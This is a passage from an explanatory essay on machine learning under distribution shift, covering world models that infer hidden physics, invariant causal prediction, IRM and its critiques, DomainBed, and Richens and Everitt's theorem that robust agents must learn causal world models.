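
If gravity changes in the middle of a clip, the predictor takes even longer to adjust. In the two-value example, ten steps at g = 4 bring the log-odds to about −5. If gravity then jumps to 9, another ten steps only bring them back to zero. Training on clips with constant gravity does not reward a predictor for discarding old evidence. The ellipse-fitting transformer has a similar problem after a planet is pushed.

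Researchers have used this approach for years. Liu and colleagues cite context-aware dynamics models (2020), which infer a description of the current dynamics from the trajectory so far, and rapid motor adaptation (2021), which helps legged robots adjust to changing dynamics. Domain randomization (2017) is simpler. It trains a controller across many variations without an input that identifies the current one.

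### Hidden mass, drag and stiffness

The formula for the best forecast also implies that inferring a hidden parameter doesn't lower a model's error if the average outcome is the same for every value of that parameter. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in trained JEPAs. In the paper's simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness. A linear probe measures how well each parameter can be recovered from the latent, with an R² of 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 for none.

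Stiffness has almost no effect on how an object moves, but it strongly affects the force on the finger. The stiffness R² depended more on what a model predicted than on what data it received. It was −0.01 for a model that received touch data but predicted only future latents, 0.43 for one that received only images but predicted touch, and 0.50 for one that both received and predicted touch.

The same happened on recordings of a real robot. A linear probe recovered the current force with an R² of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force data. Training that network to predict only latents reduced the R² to −0.16, while training it to predict force as well kept it at 0.88. Losing a quantity in this way is the encoder omission in Liu and colleagues' bound, and the model would need a new encoder if that quantity later began to matter.

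Predicting further ahead also changed what the latents contained. Velocity barely affects the next frame but has a large effect on the sixteenth. In one setting, models that predicted only the next frame gave a velocity R² of 0.30. Tripling the number of next-frame predictions raised it to 0.39, while predicting 1, 4 and 16 frames ahead with the same total weight raised it to 0.64. These last two results are better evidence for the value of longer forecasts than the encoder swap is, because they differ only in how far ahead the model predicts. However, these models predicted each horizon directly, without feeding their own forecasts back in.

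Probe results can still mislead about what the forecasts depend on. In one model, a probe could read drag only weakly from the latents, yet the forecast glide distance shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets designed to expose the parameters. A probe could read drag from that model almost perfectly on gliding objects, but the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide further.

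The extra targets raised the mass probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push still depended on mass only 23% as strongly as it should have, up from 5%. Training a new prediction head directly on the difference between pushing and not pushing cut the error in that effect from 0.34 to 0.19 without changing the latent. A representation can therefore contain the right parameter even when the predictor uses it badly.

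This simulation draws all its parameters from fixed ranges that training covers. The results are evidence about inferring hidden dynamics within those ranges, and the two-value example shows why they may not hold outside them.

### Video prediction from a single frame

A model that cannot observe past motion cannot infer a hidden parameter. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained video models that generate the rest of a clip from its first frame and a list of actions. In the example with two gravities, such a model would have to forecast a gain of 0.65 every time.

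The benchmark has eight simulated tasks, each with one test set from the training conditions and another from outside them. The shifts involve longer ropes, more cubes, different amounts of water or parts of the workspace that training left out. None of them changes gravity. The table shows pixel errors, multiplied by 1,000, for five of the tasks.

| Task | Familiar conditions | Outside training | Ratio |
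|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | 2.92 | 2.95 | 1.0 |
| Two-link arm | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Pour water | 2.63 | 3.49 | 1.3 |
| Move a cloth | 10.67 | 23.82 | 2.2 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 1.43 | 6.56 | 4.6 |

The robot arm obeys the same mechanics in both tests but has to reach further than it did in training. This driver shift produced the largest increase in error in the table. A larger model reduced prediction error for the arm from 6.55 to 4.45 outside training conditions and from 1.45 to 1.18 within them, but most of the gap remained.

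Xue and colleagues conclude that their models rely heavily on appearance instead of learning the physics. That is plausible for the arm, but pixel errors from different scenes aren't directly comparable, because a larger cloth has more pixels that can be wrong. When they let the two grippers holding the cloth move independently, the error was 9.39 in familiar conditions and 5.46 outside training, so the unfamiliar scenes must have been easier to draw. A comparison with the lowest attainable error would show whether a higher error comes from a harder scene or a worse model, as with the noise in Kejun Liu's recurrent networks.

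### Building in the conservation of energy

A different approach is to restrict the model to forecasts that respect a known principle. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DreamSAC*, built a world model around a Hamiltonian, a function H(q, p) that gives a system's energy from its positions q and momenta p. Positions and momenta then change according to

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + force from the agent's action

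These equations keep H constant when the agent takes no action. The network learns H from video, and its design keeps H unchanged when the whole scene is rotated or shifted. During pretraining, the agent earns a reward for actions that change the energy, so it collects data about how the system responds to force.

Tang and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged walker under 1.5 times normal gravity. In the test without adaptation, they froze the pretrained world model and trained a controller on its forecasts. In the test with adaptation, they continued training the model and a controller for 500,000 steps under the new conditions. The version of DreamerV3 tested here, a general-purpose world model without the Hamiltonian, used novelty-seeking exploration.

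| Model | Reward without adaptation | Reward after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSAC | 125 | 500 |
| DreamerV3 | 87 | 168 |

DreamSAC's advantage is mostly in adaptation. It led by 38 points before the extra training and by 332 afterwards. It earned 997 for walking under normal gravity, so even the adapted model lost about half its reward.

The form of the Hamiltonian suggests why. For a falling ball,

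H = p²/(2m) + mgh

where m is its mass and h its height. Energy is conserved whatever the value of g, so the principle of conservation says nothing about how strong gravity is. A model with this structure still has to learn g from data, but when gravity changes, only one number in the formula is wrong. That is a small repair of the kind that the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts, although nobody has shown that DreamSAC's network stores gravity as one separate number. The symmetry may even get in the way. The term mgh changes when the ball alone moves up, so a Hamiltonian that ignores shifts of the whole scene can include it only if the latent also represents the ground.

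Friction turns motion into heat, so the energy of the moving parts is not conserved. DreamSAC's built-in structure gave no clear benefit in this case. With friction doubled in a running task, DreamSAC scored 120 after adaptation (standard deviation 41) and a standard DreamerV3 scored 119 (standard deviation 62).

Tang and colleagues also replaced the symmetric network for H with an ordinary one and report that the prediction error for the walker under 1.5 times gravity rose from 1.00 to 4.97. However, the full model's figure, 1.0044, also appears in their table of general prediction accuracy for the walker, which doesn't mention changed gravity. Unless that table also used the stronger gravity, the comparison may not have tested a change in gravity. If it did, it would be the most direct evidence that the structure helps with unfamiliar gravity.

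## Searching for predictors that hold across several data sources

DreamSAC relies on a law known in advance to hold when gravity changes. People who forecast electricity demand, income or hospital deaths rarely have such a law. But they may have data from several countries, years or hospitals, and can look for relations that hold in all of them, hoping that these will also hold in the next one. The literature calls each data source an "environment" or a "domain".

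### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure:

1. Pick a set of candidate variables and regress the target on them in every data source.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all sources. Reject the set if they differ by more than chance allows.
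3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one.
4. Keep only the variables that appear in every accepted set.

In the scarf example, suppose that, in suitable units, demand is minus the temperature plus noise of variance 1, and scarf sales are minus the temperature plus separate noise of variance 1. Temperature has a variance of 1 in country A and 4 in country B.

| Variables used | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Verdict |
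|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | Reject |
| Scarf sales | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Reject |
| Temperature | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Temperature and scarf sales | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | Accept |

Only temperature appears in both accepted sets, so the procedure identifies it as a cause. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, it accepts that set at least 95% of the time. Whenever it does, every variable that appears in all the accepted sets is a direct cause.

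The drawback of this guarantee is that the procedure often identifies no causes. If the two countries had the same weather and differed only in how much their scarf fashions varied, demand would have a variance of 2 in both. The empty set would then pass the test, so the overlap would be empty. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables differ between the sources, but some of the differences have to affect the causes.

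Peters and colleagues assume that the target's mechanism and its noise are the same in every source, so nothing may intervene on the target itself. Their main results also assume that relations are linear and that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. Leaving out a direct cause, or replacing it with an indirect one, can make the test fail.

One application of the procedure used gene-knockout data, where the activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more after researchers had knocked out other genes. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the test found no significant difference between knockout and ordinary data. This makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, though other sets of genes could also pass the test.

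### Direct causes and the worst case

Direct causes are the safest predictors when anything except the target's mechanism may change. If a predictor gives scarf sales any weight, a large enough giveaway of scarves can make its error arbitrarily large. An extreme enough temperature can do the same if the temperature coefficient is slightly wrong. With −0.95 instead of −1, a temperature 100 units from normal adds 0.05² × 100² = 25 to the squared error. Only a predictor with exactly the mechanism's coefficients has a bounded error under every such change, and its mean squared error is the variance of the target's noise.

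*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) states the general result, which covers any intervention that leaves the target's average response to its causes unchanged and keeps the target's noise within a finite range. Across these interventions, a predictor has the lowest worst-case error if and only if it computes that average response from the direct causes alone. In a separate theorem about agents, robustness implies causal knowledge.

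The result does not cover mechanism shifts, such as the households' reversed response to the weather, and it holds only if the forecaster observes all the direct causes.

### When the shift has a limit

Most real changes are limited in size, and then a predictor can do better by using more than the causes. Suppose an analyst estimates a region's electricity demand from how cold it is and from the carbon emissions of its power stations, which are an effect of demand. In suitable units,

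demand = cold + noise of variance 1

emissions = demand + noise of variance 1 + offset

The offset depends on which power stations are running. It was +1 in half of the training years and −1 in the other half. If the analyst gives emissions a weight of w and cold a weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error under an offset of size δ is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + δ²)

Using only the cause (w = 0) gives an error of 1 whatever the offset. But for any finite δ, the error is lowest at w = 1/(2 + δ²), where it is below 1. An analyst who knows a limit on the offset should therefore give some weight to emissions, even though they don't influence demand.

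*Anchor regression* (2018) offers a way to choose that weight from data. It uses an "anchor", a variable from outside the system that separates the training data into groups, such as the year in this example. The method splits each prediction error into the part the anchor explains and the rest, and then minimises

average square of the rest + γ × average square of the part the anchor explains

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. Here, the anchor explains an error of −w times the offset, and the average square of this error in training is w². The objective is therefore (1 − w)² + w² + γw², which matches the earlier formula with δ² = γ. Setting γ to 9 gives the best protection against offsets up to three times as large as those in training.

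| Largest offset after training | Best weight on emissions | Worst error with that weight | Worst error, ordinary regression | Error, cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11.67 | 1 |

Ordinary regression becomes worse than the causal predictor only when the offset is more than twice as large as in training. In this example, anchor regression approaches the causal predictor as the possible shift grows without bound.

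### Coloured digits

Invariant causal prediction has to test every set of variables, and 30 variables already give more than a billion sets. Images pose a further problem, because their variables are pixels, and the causes of interest are objects in the world. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore search for an invariant representation instead of a set of variables. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains an encoder Φ and a classifier w to

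minimise the sum of R(w∘Φ, P) over all data sources P,

on condition that w is the best classifier on top of Φ for each source separately

where w∘Φ means that the encoder processes the input first and the classifier second. The condition excludes a latent if it calls for one classifier in one source and a different one in another.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which they made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but how often the colour matched the label depended on the data source.

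| Feature | Agrees with label, training source 1 | Agrees with label, training source 2 | Agrees with label, test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour alone gives 85% accuracy on the pooled training data. When colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often, so the predictively optimal classifier always follows colour, which is right only 10% of the time in the test source. IRM's condition rules out this classifier. A red digit has label 1 with 80% probability in one training source and 90% in the other, so no single set of predicted probabilities can be best for both. Shape indicates the correct label with 75% probability in both training sources.

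The table gives the published accuracies, averaged over ten runs. Ordinary training here is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which lowers the average error on the pooled data.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

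IRM was about 17 points less accurate than ordinary training on the training data, but about 50 points more accurate on the test data. Its test accuracy was within about 6 points of the colour-blind model's, whose designers knew to remove the colour. Ordinary training exceeded 85% accuracy on the training data, the most that colour and shape allow, so that network had probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels.

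### A zero penalty without invariance

The condition in IRM is hard to enforce, so the version that Arjovsky and colleagues actually trained, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises the sum over sources of

R(Φ, P) + λ × (slope of R(w·Φ, P) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The slope is zero when neither shrinking nor stretching all the outputs would reduce the error in that source. This is a weaker requirement than invariance, as a small calculation shows. Write label, shape and colour as +1 or −1, use squared error, and suppose shape agrees with the label 90% of the time instead of 75%. The invariant predictor, 0.8 × shape, has an error of 0.36 in every source. But the predictor

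0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

also has a slope of zero in every source, however reliable the colour is. Its errors in the two training sources are 0.30 and 0.24, so IRMv1 prefers it to the invariant predictor at any value of λ. When the colours are reversed, its error rises to 0.76. It still classifies every digit by shape, which has the larger weight, so the harm is in its confidence and not in its accuracy. With the original 75%, no such second solution exists.

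*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 fails on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is the unstable one.

### Too few data sources

Even the exact condition can fail when there are few sources and many nuisance features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label shifts the average of each feature up or down. For some features this shift is the same in every source, while for the nuisance features it varies. Two nuisance features, such as the colour and the background of a photograph, are enough to show why the condition fails. The table shows the average of each feature when the label is +1, and the signs reverse when the label is −1.

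| Data source | Colour | Background | Colour + background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training source 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Training source 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New source | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The sum of the two nuisance features looks perfectly invariant in training. If each feature has independent noise of variance 1, the sum classifies 99.8% of the training examples correctly, while a truly invariant feature with an average of 1 would classify only 84% correctly. In the new source, the sum is right 0.2% of the time. A third training source with averages of 2 and 1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its averages add up to 3.

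Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training sources than nuisance dimensions, and otherwise relies on nuisance features. Colored MNIST has two sources and one nuisance feature, but a photo collection may have a handful of sources and many nuisance features. Arjovsky and colleagues had also found that their linear theory required many sources, but hoped two would often be enough in practice.

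For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training distribution. On sources that differ enough from training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy is close to zero if the nuisance correlations are reversed. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective cannot rule it out, but not that training would find it.

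### DomainBed and well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four researchers behind IRM, then compared it with its rivals in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a test suite called DomainBed with nine training methods and seven image datasets, and for each dataset they held out one source at a time for testing. They gave every method 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out source and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training performs as well as the best of the other methods.

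It also beat the best earlier published averages on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work on two of these datasets. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because all nine methods used the same networks and tuning procedure.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. IRM's settings for Colored MNIST, for example, came from a random search over 50 trials and include a penalty weight of about 91,257, according to *Fishr* (2021). Anyone using IRM on a new problem has to choose such a number without seeing the test source. On Colored MNIST, picking the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training sources would favour a colour-based model, at 85%, over a shape-based one, at 75%. Leaving out one training source at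 a time would not help either, because colour is also a good guide in the source left out.

### Causal features in sixteen real tasks

DomainBed compares training methods, so a poor result doesn't show whether the method or the idea behind it is at fault. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the idea more directly, using causal features chosen by hand. It used 16 classification tasks on tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had several domains, some for training and others for testing.

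They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influenced the target and it was hard to argue that the target influenced it. A wider set, "arguably causal", added features whose influence was plausible but uncertain, or where cause and effect might run both ways. To sort the features, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning diabetes influences them.

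| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within statistical error. In 7 tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains with all features than with only causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model predicted the majority outcome for everyone. Models restricted to causal features essentially predicted the majority outcome in 7 of the 16 tasks, so their accuracy often had very little room to fall.

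In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy outside the training domains. IRM and similar methods did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run these methods. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all the features works well. Suppose the domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, while the chance of each outcome given all the features stays the same. The best possible classifier in one domain is then also the best in every other, whichever features it uses. With a moderate number of features and enough data, standard methods can come close to that classifier, so dropping features only removes information.

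### Mislabelled causes, missing causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test what causal theory claims. They point to the study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. In three tasks with large gaps between the causal and full models, this relation changed the most for several "causal" features, including place of birth and race in the income task. It barely changed for many features outside the causal set. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some causes or lacked data on others.

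Mislabelling is the weaker explanation. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these subsets beat the full set of features. The exceptions came from a task of predicting students' answers, where leaving out the skill a question tested improved accuracy, although that skill surely influences the answer. These checks do not cover every combination of several mislabelled features. But if researchers relabelled features as non-causal whenever their relation to the target changed, causal features would be stable by definition and the hypothesis would be untestable.

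Missing causes are a more serious problem, because they make even a correctly labelled cause look unstable. Suppose income rises by 1 unit for each unit of education and by 1 for each unit of family wealth, which the survey doesn't record. If wealth rises by 0.5 per unit of education in one state and is unrelated to it in another, a regression of income on education gives a coefficient of 1.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, even though the mechanism for income is the same in both. A non-causal feature that reflects wealth, such as the number of cars a family owns, would improve the forecast in both states. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the theorem about worst-case error doesn't apply to such data, but they question how often its assumptions hold.

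The mechanism can also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. In that case, even a complete list of causes would not give a predictor that transfers.

Both sides agree about mild shifts. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations modelled on the work on anchor regression and found that causal features give the best accuracy only after a strong shift. Machlanski and colleagues' own simulation supports this less well than it seems to. They generate the target as

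y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise of variance 1

where they call x causal and the features r non-causal, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. If each feature in r has variance 1 and the squares of the coefficients b add up to B, the error of the model that uses everything rises from 1 to 1 + 4B, while the model that uses only x stays at 1 + B. But the equation produces y from r, so r is a cause of y if one reads it literally. The change in s is then a mechanism shift, and the simulation says little about non-causal features.

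### Benchmarks that cannot show the harm

A model that relies on a nuisance feature can still rank first if the feature remains useful in the test source. In Colored MNIST, a model that predicts from colour beats one that predicts from shape whenever colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. The colour-based model would therefore rank first on a test source with 80% agreement, even though that is below the training average of 85%. The benchmark reveals the harm only if the correlation weakens enough or reverses.

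Machlanski and colleagues believe that the non-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks changed too little between domains for causal features to have an advantage. They cite spurious correlation reversal, a condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo proposed in 2024, as an example of how large a shift may have to be.

Image benchmarks have a similar limitation. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset that focuses on spurious correlations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had themselves noted that in the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to an image. Ordinary training should do well under those conditions, so its success in DomainBed is weak evidence of how it would perform if a correlation reversed.

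Average results can hide poor performance on one of a benchmark's sources. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports results for each Colored MNIST source separately. The standard methods did well when colour and label agreed 80% or 90% of the time in the held-out source, but poorly when the held-out source reversed the correlation. Adding a second source with a reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the median, so performance depended heavily on which sources the methods were trained on.

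When a correlation reverses, however, the specialised methods may still gain little over ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and found that such methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they performed much worse than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

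### Modelling the data source

More recent work drops the assumption that the source has no direct effect on the target. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, two identical X-rays can receive different labels, and no representation of the X-ray can make the label independent of the hospital. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) proposes modeling the hospital's effect and then averaging over it. In the main version, a neural network computes a score from the image, and each hospital adds its own constant, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates. For a new hospital with no labelled data, the forecast averages over that distribution.

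Estimating the constants can change what the model learns about the image. Suppose a diagnostic score equals the severity of the disease plus a constant, which is +1 in hospital A and −1 in hospital B. Severity averages 0 in A and 2 in B, with a variance of 1 in each. Both hospitals then have an average score of 1, and a single line predicting score from severity in the pooled data has a slope of only 0.5. Fitting a separate constant for each hospital gives the correct slope of 1.

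Slavutsky and Blei report that their models outperform invariance methods in several difficult settings. They aim for low average error over new sources, so this result does not conflict with the theorem about the worst case. The model assumes that the constants are independent of the inputs. If stricter hospitals tend to receive more severe cases, severity helps predict a new hospital's constant, and a slope below 1 would give better forecasts on average.

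### Choosing which invariance to demand

IRM requires the outcome to have the same distribution in every source once the latent is known. This requirement is wrong for anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. Suppose that in every hospital, a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having the disease. Where half of patients have the disease, the chance is 89%. A method that requires the probability of disease given the symptom to be stable would discard the symptom, even though the mechanism that produces it is the same everywhere. This may be one reason anti-causal features were useful in Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

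Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three causal structures, each of which calls for a different invariance:

- If the target causes the features, the latent should be independent of the source once the target is known.
- If the features cause the target and a hidden variable affects the features, the target should be independent of the source once the latent is known.
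- If a hidden variable affects both the target and some of its effects, the latent should be independent of the source outright.

Their method, SaCRL, measures how badly a latent violates each condition and gradually puts more weight on the condition that the latent can satisfy while still predicting well. The test must include prediction accuracy because a constant latent trivially satisfies the first and third conditions. Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL recovers the true structure in synthetic data, beats methods with a fixed invariance on Colored MNIST, and achieves the best accuracy so far on three other DomainBed datasets. The synthetic results are more relevant evidence about causal structure than the results on those three datasets, which were not designed around spurious correlations.

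### Learning from a few interventions

Interventions can break correlations that always hold in passively collected data. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows how easily a network can fail to use interventional data. In its synthetic example, a binary variable A causes another, B, and B always equals A unless an intervention sets B at random. Both can be recovered from the input, but the boundary for A is more complicated. Of the 40,000 training examples, 400 came from interventions.

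A network that outputs B as its prediction of A is right in 99.5% of these training examples, so learning the harder boundary does little to reduce the training loss. The table shows the trained networks' accuracy in predicting A.

| Training | Accuracy without intervention | Accuracy under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 58.56% |
| Ordinary, with interventional data given equal weight | 93.24% | 68.65% |

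Always guessing 1 would have done slightly better under intervention than ordinary training, since A equals 1 in 60% of cases. Equal weighting helped because it made the shortcut right in only 75% of the weighted training data, but a large gap remained.

After an intervention on B, A and B are independent, so their latents should be too. Equal weighting does not use this fact. Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, uses it by adding a penalty for any statistical dependence between the latents on the interventional examples. Between the two networks in the table, a measure of this dependence fell from 0.786 to 0.537 as accuracy under intervention rose. For linear models, Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that enforcing independence lowers the error under intervention if a large enough share of the training data is interventional. They also report that RepLIn is more robust than ordinary training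 in tests on face images and toxic online comments.

RepLIn requires information about which examples come from interventions and which variable each intervention changed. It also requires an already trusted causal graph that shows what causes that variable. Invariant causal prediction requires only data source labels, but it may not identify the causes.

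## The theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Invariant prediction and its successors aim to make a model robust by finding causal structure. Conversely, if an agent already copes well with many changes in its environment, its decisions may show that it has causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, and it holds for any architecture and training method.

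Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. People had long cited the theorem for the much stronger claim that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it, which is similar to Richens and Everitt's result.

### The task, the shifts and the assumptions

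Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal model that includes every common cause of its variables. An agent observes some or none of these variables and makes one decision. The decision and some of the variables determine the agent's utility, whose average it tries to maximize. Regret is again how far the agent falls short of the best attainable result, now measured in expected utility under the same shift. Forecasting is a special case in which the decision is the forecast and the utility is minus the prediction error.

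The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 3 to it or swap yes and no. A more general intervention could presuppose the causal graph. For example, an intervention can't make rain depend on clouds if clouds already depend on rain, because that would create a loop. The theorem also requires shifts that hide some of the agent's observations, and mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

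The agent receives a description of each shift before it decides. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so has to base the new decisions on medical knowledge.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The decision must not influence any environment variable that affects the utility, although it can affect the utility directly. The best policy must also depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. This second assumption fails for someone who doesn't mind carrying an umbrella, because they would always carry one and would not have to know anything about the weather.

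Richens and Everitt then prove both directions:

- **Sufficiency.** An agent with the correct causal model can calculate the best decision under any described shift, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.
- **Necessity.** For almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

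"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome when the utility depends only on the outcome's average. The recovered model also covers everything the agent observes, because observations influence the utility through the agent's decision. If an agent planned electricity generation by watching scarf sales, the model recovered from its policies would have to include how scarf sales depend on the weather, even though scarves don't affect electricity demand.

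### Finding the chance of rain from an umbrella

The necessity proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. The example below uses invented numbers and follows Richens and Everitt's simplified version of the proof for a yes-or-no decision. A commuter must decide whether to take an umbrella before looking outside. Clouds influence rain, and rain affects the commuter's utility.

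| Decision | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 |

The commuter should leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is below 30%. The sky is cloudy on 80% of days, and it rains on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. The commuter knows this, but an observer knows only the utilities. The observer also has an imaginary machine that can force clouds, clear the sky, force rain or keep the day dry. To find p, the chance of rain when the machine forces clouds, the observer proceeds as follows:

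1. Announce that the machine will force clouds. The commuter takes the umbrella.
2. Choose an intervention that calls for the opposite decision. If the machine keeps the day dry, the utilities alone show that the umbrella should stay at home.
3. Announce a mixture, with forced clouds at probability q and a dry day otherwise. The chance of rain is now q × p.
4. Raise q from 0 until the commuter starts taking the umbrella. This happens at q = 0.5.
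5. Solve for p. At the switch both decisions are equally good, so 0.5 × p = 0.3 and p = 0.6.

There is only one switch because the expected utility of each decision is a straight line in q, and two different lines cross at most once. The observer finds the other probabilities in the same way.

| Weather under study | Mixed with | Switch at q | Chance of rain in the weather under study |
|---|---|---|---|
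| Forced clouds | Dry day | 0.50 | 0.3 / 0.50 = 0.6 |
| Cleared sky | Forced rain | 0.78 | 1 − 0.7 / 0.78 = 0.1 |
| No intervention | Dry day | 0.60 | 0.3 / 0.60 = 0.5 |

Rain is more likely when clouds are forced than when the sky is cleared, so clouds influence rain. If rain influenced clouds instead, changing the clouds would not affect the rain. The last row then gives the share of cloudy days, c. Since 0.6c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5, c must be 0.8. The observer has now recovered the whole causal model without observing the clouds.

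In the general proof, the observer works backwards from the utility in the same order, finding the mechanisms of the variables that directly affect it, then those of their causes, and so on. For a variable with many possible values, the observer uses a local intervention that leaves one value unchanged and merges all the others, so that each switching point gives one unknown probability.

### When the commuter makes small mistakes

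Suppose the commuter's regret can be as high as δ = 0.03. In the mixture of forced clouds and dry days, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella exceeds that of taking it by 0.3 − 0.6q. This difference is within 0.03 of zero when q is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the commuter can switch anywhere in that range. The observer would then infer a chance of rain between 0.3/0.55 ≈ 0.55 and 0.3/0.45 ≈ 0.67.

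Richens and Everitt's bound applies to Q, the difference in expected utility between the two decisions in the weather under study. To a first approximation,

error in Q ≤ δ × (1 − Q/Δ)

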